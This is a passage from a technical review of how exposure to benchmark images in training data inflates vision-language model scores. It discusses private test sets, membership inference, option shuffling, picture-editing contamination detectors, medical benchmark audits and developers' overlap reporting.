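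However, the results for Claude don't look much like memorisation. Seeing the public scans raised its accuracy by only 1.7 points, and the gain should have been larger if it had memorised something useful about them. The gap between public and private scans arises because the private scans lowered its accuracy by 13.3 points. Memorisation fits GPT-5.2's results better, since the public scans raised its accuracy by 9.2 points and the private ones lowered it by 4.2.

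The models may be more familiar with the format of the public scans and so make mistakes on the private ones, which would be domain exposure. The patients may also differ between the two groups. About 92% of the checklist questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will do better in the group where the findings are more common. Liu, Gu and colleagues say their analysis can't separate familiarity from other differences between the groups.

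MedGemma, a medical model from Google, shows almost no gap, but it can't serve as a reference model because it scored about as well as random guessing (48.1% on the public questions). A model that guesses will do equally badly on easy and hard scans.

The study also shows why questions for both groups of scans must be generated the same way. An earlier version used different methods for the two groups and suggested that models relied on the image much more for public scans. Most of that difference vanished when the researchers used the same method for both. The models saw each scan as one picture with 144 small slices, so the results may not hold for systems that can view slices at full size.

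Zhang, Kang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing patients within one pathology test. Some of these patients also appeared in the training data of a model called WSI-LLaVA. The model scored 3 to 8 points higher on them than on the other patients, which the researchers regard as a consistent effect of leakage.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. In the largest comparison, the model correctly answered 65.9% of 325 questions for leaked patients and 62.1% of 58 questions for clean ones. That 3.8-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper's four comparisons also aren't independent confirmations, because at least two share questions.

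Other medical studies found smaller gaps or none. *MedReaMM* (2026), a test of diagnosis from published case reports, found no notable drop on cases from 2025, which its creators assumed were too recent for the models' training data. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* reports that language models ranked in largely the same order on private brain MRI cases as on public case reports, though some did worse. Exposure that helped every model about equally would also leave the rankings similar, so the similar rankings aren't strong evidence either way.

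Zero-shot accuracy can be low even on public datasets. *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (Ranario, 2025) tested models on 26 plant, pest and disease datasets from a public collection, without a private set for comparison. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged about 62% on multiple-choice questions, while a conventional classifier trained on each dataset got over 95%, which shows that the images contained enough information for near-perfect scores.

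Models would probably score lower on newly collected farm photographs than on PlantVillage, a popular dataset, for reasons unrelated to exposure. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) points out that PlantVillage shows well-centred leaves against plain backgrounds, and that models trained on it often fail on photographs farmers take in the field. Comparing scores on the two sets would therefore measure the change in background as well as any exposure.

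### Refreshed questions and unusual subjects

Replacing a test's questions can also keep it new. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for MMBench, the multiple-choice test of image understanding. Its system searches for images uploaded within the past year, has language models write questions about them, and checks the answers with other software. Each update costs about $30 and takes one or two hours. The first produced 5,900 questions, and in samples checked by hand, 96% of the answers were correct.

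Six open models ranked in roughly the same order on the old and new versions, with a correlation of 0.89 between their average scores. But a recently uploaded picture may be old, and the paper acknowledges that common objects and styles will be familiar even in new pictures. The ranking may also depend on which models write the questions. Qwen2.5-VL beat the newer Qwen3-VL by 2.7 points when OpenAI and Google models wrote them. When the test was rebuilt with Qwen3 models replacing those models in several roles, Qwen3-VL led by 2.5 points.

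*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on unusual subjects, much as Let It Wag! did with rare classes. Its 100 datasets, selected from a public sharing site, cover material such as X-rays, aerial photographs and factory defects. Models had to find and name every object in a picture. GroundingDINO, a model built for this task, scored 49.2 out of 100 on an earlier collection from the same site, but 15.7 on the new one and 2.1 on its medical images.

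These datasets are unusual, but they are public, so they are not held out. The researchers deliberately included some whose class names are hard to interpret, such as "DIP" and "MCP" for finger joints. A model might be able to detect the joints but fail to match them to the abbreviations. Small detectors trained on each dataset's own labelled examples scored about 55, so the objects can be detected. The low zero-shot scores therefore reflect some mixture of unfamiliar pictures and uninformative names.

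### How a private test set loses its value

Once a private test set is published, any model trained afterwards may have trained on its images. LAION-C is now public, so its creators ask developers not to train on it except for analysis. It remains useful for models whose training data cutoff came before its release, but a good score from a later model would raise the same doubts as a good score on ImageNet-C.

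Testing a model through its developer's servers can expose the images too, since the developer receives them and might keep them for training. Li and Flanigan suspected this had happened with one of their text datasets. In a zero-shot test, the developer receives the images and answer options but not the correct answers, so any images later used for training would be unlabelled unless someone added labels. Tests that include worked examples in the prompt also reveal the correct answers for those examples.

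To reduce this risk, Liu, Gu and colleagues ran the open models on their own computers and reached Claude and GPT-5.2 through connections with special privacy protections. Zhang, Kang and colleagues recommend that developers upload their models to an isolated server that holds the test data, and that part of the test never be released. This works only if developers agree to share their models.

Repeated submissions can inflate the best score on a private test, even if the test images are never released. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, to a private test of 1,000 images. The standard error of each score is about 0.95 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.8 points too high on average, just by chance. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, and Recht and colleagues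 found little sign of it on ImageNet after years of reuse. Still, Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest limiting how often developers can submit.

Keeping a test set private also makes its labelling errors harder to find. Because ImageNet's images were public, Kisel and colleagues could show that many of its labels were wrong. If a private test had similar errors, a good model might lose ten points on it, and outsiders could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the model's scores on public tests came from memorisation.

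## Can exposure be tested directly when the training data are secret?

New and private test sets show how well a model does on images it hasn't trained on, but not whether it trained on the old test images. Anyone can search open training data for copies of those images, but when the data are secret, outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in how the model behaves.

Several groups have built tests for such signs. These tests often detect models that researchers have deliberately trained on a benchmark, but they do much worse when a model has seen an image once or twice among hundreds of millions, as is likely for a photograph from Oxford Pets.

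### Guessing membership from a model's confidence

Membership inference tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular item was in its training data. Items that were are called members. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, the methods rely on models often being more confident about items they trained on. For a model that answers in words, a typical test runs like this:

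1. Show the model an image and ask for a description.
2. Record the probability the model gave to each word it produced.
3. Turn these into one score, for example by averaging the log probabilities of the least likely words.
4. Compare the score with a threshold set on images whose membership is already known.

Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member of the training set gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and some methods have exceeded 0.8.

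Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that much of this success came from differences between the members and non-members in the test collections. In one collection, the members were COCO photographs, gathered from Flickr before 2014, and the non-members were Flickr photographs from after 2024. In the other, the members were web images and the non-members were images that DALL-E generated from their captions.

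The researchers trained a small image classifier on 300 pictures from each collection. It separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.99 on the first collection and 0.87 on the second. The classifier can't have been detecting membership, because it had no access to a vision-language model. The older photographs showed more wildlife and the newer ones more man-made objects, while DALL-E's pictures differed from real ones in fine texture.

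They then built a collection in which every picture was a member, half from COCO and half from LAION. One leading method still separated the halves, with an AUC of 0.85 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.91 for LLaVA-OneVision. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) reports the same flaw in existing collections, where visual features alone gave an AUC of 0.949.

For a fair test, Zhu and colleagues used datasets with random training and test splits, where the model had trained on one split and not the other. On COCO, the image classifier's AUC fell to 0.49, so it could no longer tell the splits apart from the images alone. The membership methods' scores fell too, and none exceeded 0.57 on any of four models. With 300 images from each split, an AUC varies by about 0.024 by chance, so most of these results are hard to tell from guessing. Classifiers with full access to the models' internal states did little better, mostly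 staying below 0.65.

Zhu and colleagues say the signal is weak because models often train on each example only once, developers replace web captions with new ones that outsiders don't have, and images differ so much in complexity that any trace of membership is hidden. Newer methods face the same difficulties. *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) needs only the model's written answers. It introduces a distractor and measures how far the answers shift towards it, on the theory that they shift less when the model has trained on the image. A high AUC for this method would also be weak evidence of exposure unless the members and non-members came from the same source and period.

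### When membership inference works better

Repeated training makes exposure easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues got AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65 after ten training passes over a small dataset. Knowing the exact training text helps more, giving AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 after only three passes.

The third option is to test a whole set of images at once, which suits benchmarks well. Suppose members score higher than non-members by *d* standard deviations on average, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. If we average the scores of *n* independent images, the AUC becomes

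$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.55 for single images corresponds to *d* = 0.18, and averaging over 100 images raises it to about 0.90. Zhu and colleagues found a marked improvement of this kind.

However, averaging strengthens every difference between the two groups, including differences in date or source and differences that arose by chance. Zhu and colleagues drew their sets repeatedly from the same small pools of members and non-members. If the members in the pool happened to be slightly easier to describe, larger sets would have made that difference look like a reliable signal.

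The hardest part of testing the classic datasets is finding suitable non-members. The training and test pictures in Oxford Pets have been public for equally long, so neither group can serve as non-members for the other. A tester would need photographs from the same websites and years that were never put online, and few dataset creators are likely to have kept any.

### Shuffling answers and rewording captions

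Behavioural tests change a question slightly and check whether the model's accuracy falls. A model that has learned the material should still answer correctly after a harmless change, while one that has memorised the original might not.

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests of this kind, together called MM-Detect. For multiple-choice questions, MM-Detect moves the correct answer to a different position. A model that picks "B" because B was correct in the published version will then get the question wrong.

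The other test is for captions. The researchers hide a keyword in a picture's caption, such as "bike", and ask the model to fill it in. They then translate the caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording, and hide a keyword again. A model that can fill the gap only in the original wording may have been trained on that caption.

To see whether the tests work, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on data that included 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions. These versions scored 69.4–71.5% on the original questions and lost 2.1 to 3.4 points after shuffling. A version trained without the test questions scored 61.4% on the original questions and 61.5% after shuffling.

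The drop is in the right direction but far too small. Contamination raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on the original questions and 5.9 points on the shuffled ones. About two-thirds of the gain therefore remained after shuffling, presumably because the models had memorised the content of the answers as well as their positions.

Song and colleagues then tested twelve models from 2024 or earlier and concluded that contamination was common. Their threshold for "minor" leakage on multiple-choice questions is a drop of 0.2 points, which could easily occur by chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro met that threshold on the ScienceQA test set by losing 0.3 points, or about four questions out of 1,340.

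Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 5.3-point drop on ScienceQA's training questions is too large to be luck, but it may reflect a bias towards some answer positions rather than memorisation. Yi-VL gained 5.2 points on another benchmark when the researchers shuffled the options, which memorised positions can't explain. In the caption test, the largest drop was on Vintage, a dataset that Song and colleagues had included because it was recent and so less likely to have leaked. Rewording probably makes some captions harder to complete.

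Neither test suits the classic image datasets in their current form. Oxford Pets, for example, has no published order of answer options and no captions, only breed names.

### Editing the picture so that the answer changes

A more promising idea is to change the image itself. *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road photograph with a question about the speed limit shown on a sign. The original answer is 35, and the researchers generate a nearly identical scene in which the sign reads 45. A model that reads the sign will answer 45, but one that has memorised the original may still answer 35.

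To make such pairs, they pick a new answer at random and have GPT-4o write a detailed description of a scene that fits it. An image generator then draws the scene, guided by the outlines of the original photograph. People discard any picture that doesn't clearly support the new answer. This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar, a broader test of image understanding.

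The researchers flag a model if it does worse on the edited pictures than on the originals. They tested this method on models they had contaminated by training them on the benchmarks for one to three passes. The table gives some of the RealWorldQA results.

| Model | Original pictures | Edited pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 52.1% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, one pass over the test | 62.7% | 51.4% | −11.4 |
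| LLaVA-1.5, three passes | 79.6% | 44.8% | −34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, test mixed into 665,000 other examples, one pass | 51.8% | 50.0% | −1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 70.5% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, three passes | 85.2% | 46.6% | −38.6 |

Both clean models did better on the edited pictures, and every contaminated version did worse. The method also worked on NaturalBench, which pairs real photographs that need different answers. A clean LLaVA-1.5 scored about 66% on each half. After three training passes over one half, it scored 98.6% on that half and 52.7% on the other.

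Earlier detectors did less well on the same contaminated models. On MMStar, the researchers compared four methods across twelve contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL:

- **Picture editing** caught all twelve.
- **Rotating the answer options** and requiring a correct answer every time missed three, and it needs a clean model for comparison.
- **Replacing the wrong options** with answers to unrelated questions, which should make the test easier, missed all six versions of LLaVA-1.5.
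- **Removing the picture** and looking for improved guesses missed a version of LLaVA-1.5 with three passes of training, whose accuracy without pictures had fallen by 10.7 points.

Park and colleagues also rate MM-Detect's option shuffling as unreliable, although Song and colleagues' own contaminated models did lose accuracy when the options moved.

The fourth row of the table is closest to a web crawl. The model was trained on the leaked questions once, among many others, and its score on the original pictures didn't rise. The method flagged it because of a drop of eight questions out of 440, which could easily be chance. The case is stronger when compared with the clean model, which gained 4.3 points on the edited pictures. But Park and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that testers don't need a clean model, and there usually isn't one for a commercial model with secret training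 data.

Partial leaks could also escape because the edited questions are easier. Let *A* be a clean model's accuracy on the original pictures and *E* its accuracy on the edited ones. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the test, always gives the old answer to those questions, and otherwise behaves like the clean model. Its accuracy falls on the edited pictures only if

$$m > \frac{E - A}{E + (100 - A)}$$

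For LLaVA-1.5, the threshold is about 4% on RealWorldQA and about 24% on MMStar, where the clean model's score rises from 37.8% to 69.3%. The published searches of LAION-400M found copies of less than 5% of ImageNet's validation images, and a model is less likely to have memorised a copy than to have trained on it. Leaks of that size could go unnoticed even with a large test set.

Park and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 4.3 and 3.2 points. They assumed both models were clean, so the gains are consistent with the method but can't confirm it.

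A similar test could work for classification. A tester could replace the beagle in a well-known photograph with a boxer, keep the sofa and the lighting, and check which breed the model names. That would detect a memorised label, though a badly drawn boxer might also mislead the model.

### Four detectors on medical benchmarks

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied such tests to models with unknown exposure. It ran four detectors on four open models and three public sets of questions about medical images (SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD). It also included BLIP-2, a general-purpose model from 2023 with no documented training on any of the three sets. Any sign of exposure that also appears in BLIP-2 is probably a false alarm.

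| Detector | Possible sign of exposure | Result after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Image neighbours | A test image lies very close to one of 1.85 million figures from medical papers | The close matches showed different patients |
| Question order | A model gives the questions a higher probability in their published order than in random orders | One of two positive results survived |
| Unusual ease | A model finds some answers far less surprising than the other models do | BLIP-2 gave the same result |
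| Shared ease | Two models have the same 25 easiest questions | BLIP-2 shared them too |

The image search flagged 19 of SLAKE's images (19.8%) with one image encoder and 4 (4.2%) with another. The choice of encoder changed the result almost fivefold even though the researchers had set each encoder's threshold in the same way. They set it so that only 1% of figures in the medical collection were closer than the threshold to their nearest neighbour in that collection.

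The researchers looked at all 20 flagged images and found that, with one possible exception, each resembled a scan of the same type and view but from a different patient. SLAKE's images evidently resemble those in medical papers. The search doesn't establish that any particular model was trained even on similar images, because the 1.85 million figures come from a public collection that developers often use, not from the four models' actual training data. The models also didn't consistently assign higher probability to the correct answers for the flagged images.

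The two detectors based on ease failed outright. About 24% of SLAKE's questions were suspiciously easy for each of two models, CheXagent (built for chest X-rays) and LLaVA-OneVision, compared with the other models. The two also had the same 25 easiest questions, although the expected overlap by chance was less than one. The researchers took this as a sign of common training data until they found that BLIP-2 had the same 25 easiest questions and nearly the same share of suspicious ones.

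The cause was a difference in how the models' scores spread out. In an invented example, a question's score is its easiness multiplied by a number that depends on the model. A model with multiplier 3 scores 30 on a yes-or-no question with easiness 10 and 3 on a hard question with easiness 1. A model with multiplier 1 scores 10 and 1. The first model leads by 20 points on the easy question and by 2 on the hard one, so it seems to have memorised the easy one, although neither model has seen either question. Two of the four models in the audit had unusually low scores, which made the other two look suspicious.

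The order test did better. It assumes that a model without exposure will not systematically score the published order of a list above other orders. The researchers compared that order with 10,000 random ones. For Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, only about four random orders scored as high, while BLIP-2 did not favor the published order. LLaVA-OneVision favored the published order of PathVQA, but so did BLIP-2, probably because PathVQA groups questions from the same source.

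On a fourth dataset, OmniMedVQA, all five models tested preferred the published order and BLIP-2 didn't. The researchers call this their strongest evidence of text exposure. However, the same five models also gave a positive result when the researchers sorted the questions by answer length, an order the models are very unlikely to have seen in training. BLIP-2 again gave no positive result. It may be less sensitive to order than the newer models, in which case their contrast with BLIP-2 is weak evidence that they were exposed to the text.

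Park and colleagues had poor results with a similar test. It gave a *p*-value of 0.93 for LLaVA-1.5 on RealWorldQA before contamination and between 0.92 and 0.94 afterwards, so it did not detect three passes over the benchmark. On MMStar, it gave 0.006 for the clean version of Qwen2-VL, which looks like strong evidence of exposure. The test may have missed the contamination because training usually shuffles the examples, so the model never sees them in their published order. The test also can't be used on a model like CLIP, which scores each image separately and assigns no probability to a list of questions.

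### Exposure that leaves no trace in these tests

Suppose a model learned 196 kinds of car from millions of captioned photographs, none of them from Stanford Cars. It would be no more confident about the test photographs than about similar new ones, it would answer "BMW" if someone replaced the Audi in a picture with a BMW, and it would not favour any particular order of the questions. Every behavioural test would correctly find no memorised test items, even though the model's high score would depend entirely on concept exposure.

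These tests also miss domain exposure. A model trained on a million sketches by other people passes them on ImageNet-Sketch. Only the image search in the medical audit came close to measuring this kind of similarity, and it needed a collection of images to search.

A positive result is therefore evidence of something fairly specific, such as memorised answers or a memorised order, provided an unexposed model doesn't produce the same result. A negative result is weak evidence even against sample exposure, because a single pass over an image may leave no detectable trace. Still, if a model can't be made to behave differently on an image it trained on, memorising that image probably didn't raise its score by much.

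### Asking developers to report overlap

Developers can search their own training data, so they don't need to infer exposure from behaviour. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who publish results on a public test should also publish the overlap between that test and their training data, or release the training data. They compare this to statisticians reporting confidence intervals. Under this proposal, developers would report overlap only for the tests whose results they chose to publish, and they would choose how to measure it.

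The researchers checked the main language models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine met their standard. Four had open training data, and the other five, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, came with a published analysis or a description of how the developer had filtered the data. Among the other 21, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 had no analysis, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had too little detail about the method.

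GPT-4 is also Zhang and colleagues' main cautionary example. OpenAI reported no contamination on problems from the programming site Codeforces, but an outside tester found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the newer ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but the difference is large. A published overlap figure evidently doesn't rule out exposure if the search misses the relevant copies.

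Exposure is hard to detect even in text. Most developers search for long runs of identical words or characters, which misses translations and paraphrases. This method also produces false matches, because exam questions share stock phrases such as "Which one of the following could be". Developers choose different run lengths and thresholds, so their figures aren't comparable. Models also go through several stages of training on different data, and a report may cover only one stage.

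Zhang and colleagues first tried to get developers to adopt a shared method and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives. A developer that reports high overlap makes its scores look worse, while a competitor that reports nothing loses little.

For images, an overlap percentage alone would be close to useless, because the two counts of ImageNet copies in LAION-400M disagreed so widely. A useful report would include the encoder and threshold, the results of a manual check, a comparison of accuracy on matched and unmatched images, and the share of matched images whose captions contain the class name. OpenAI did much of this for CLIP in 2021, but not the caption analysis.

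The count of nine in 30 is more than two years old, so it doesn't show what the same companies disclose in 2026. At least some developers do publish such checks. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a compact language model for robots and other devices, includes a contamination analysis for both main training stages. Its developers searched the pretraining text for five-word sequences from the benchmark questions, gave rare sequences more weight, and considered the overlap in questions and answers together. For the later training examples, they used embeddings to find questions with the same meaning in different words.

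They counted a later training example as contaminated only if it matched a benchmark question in both its meaning and what it tested. Independently written examples on the same subject didn't count. This rule is sensible for finding leaked questions, but it means that even a developer's own report can leave out concept exposure.
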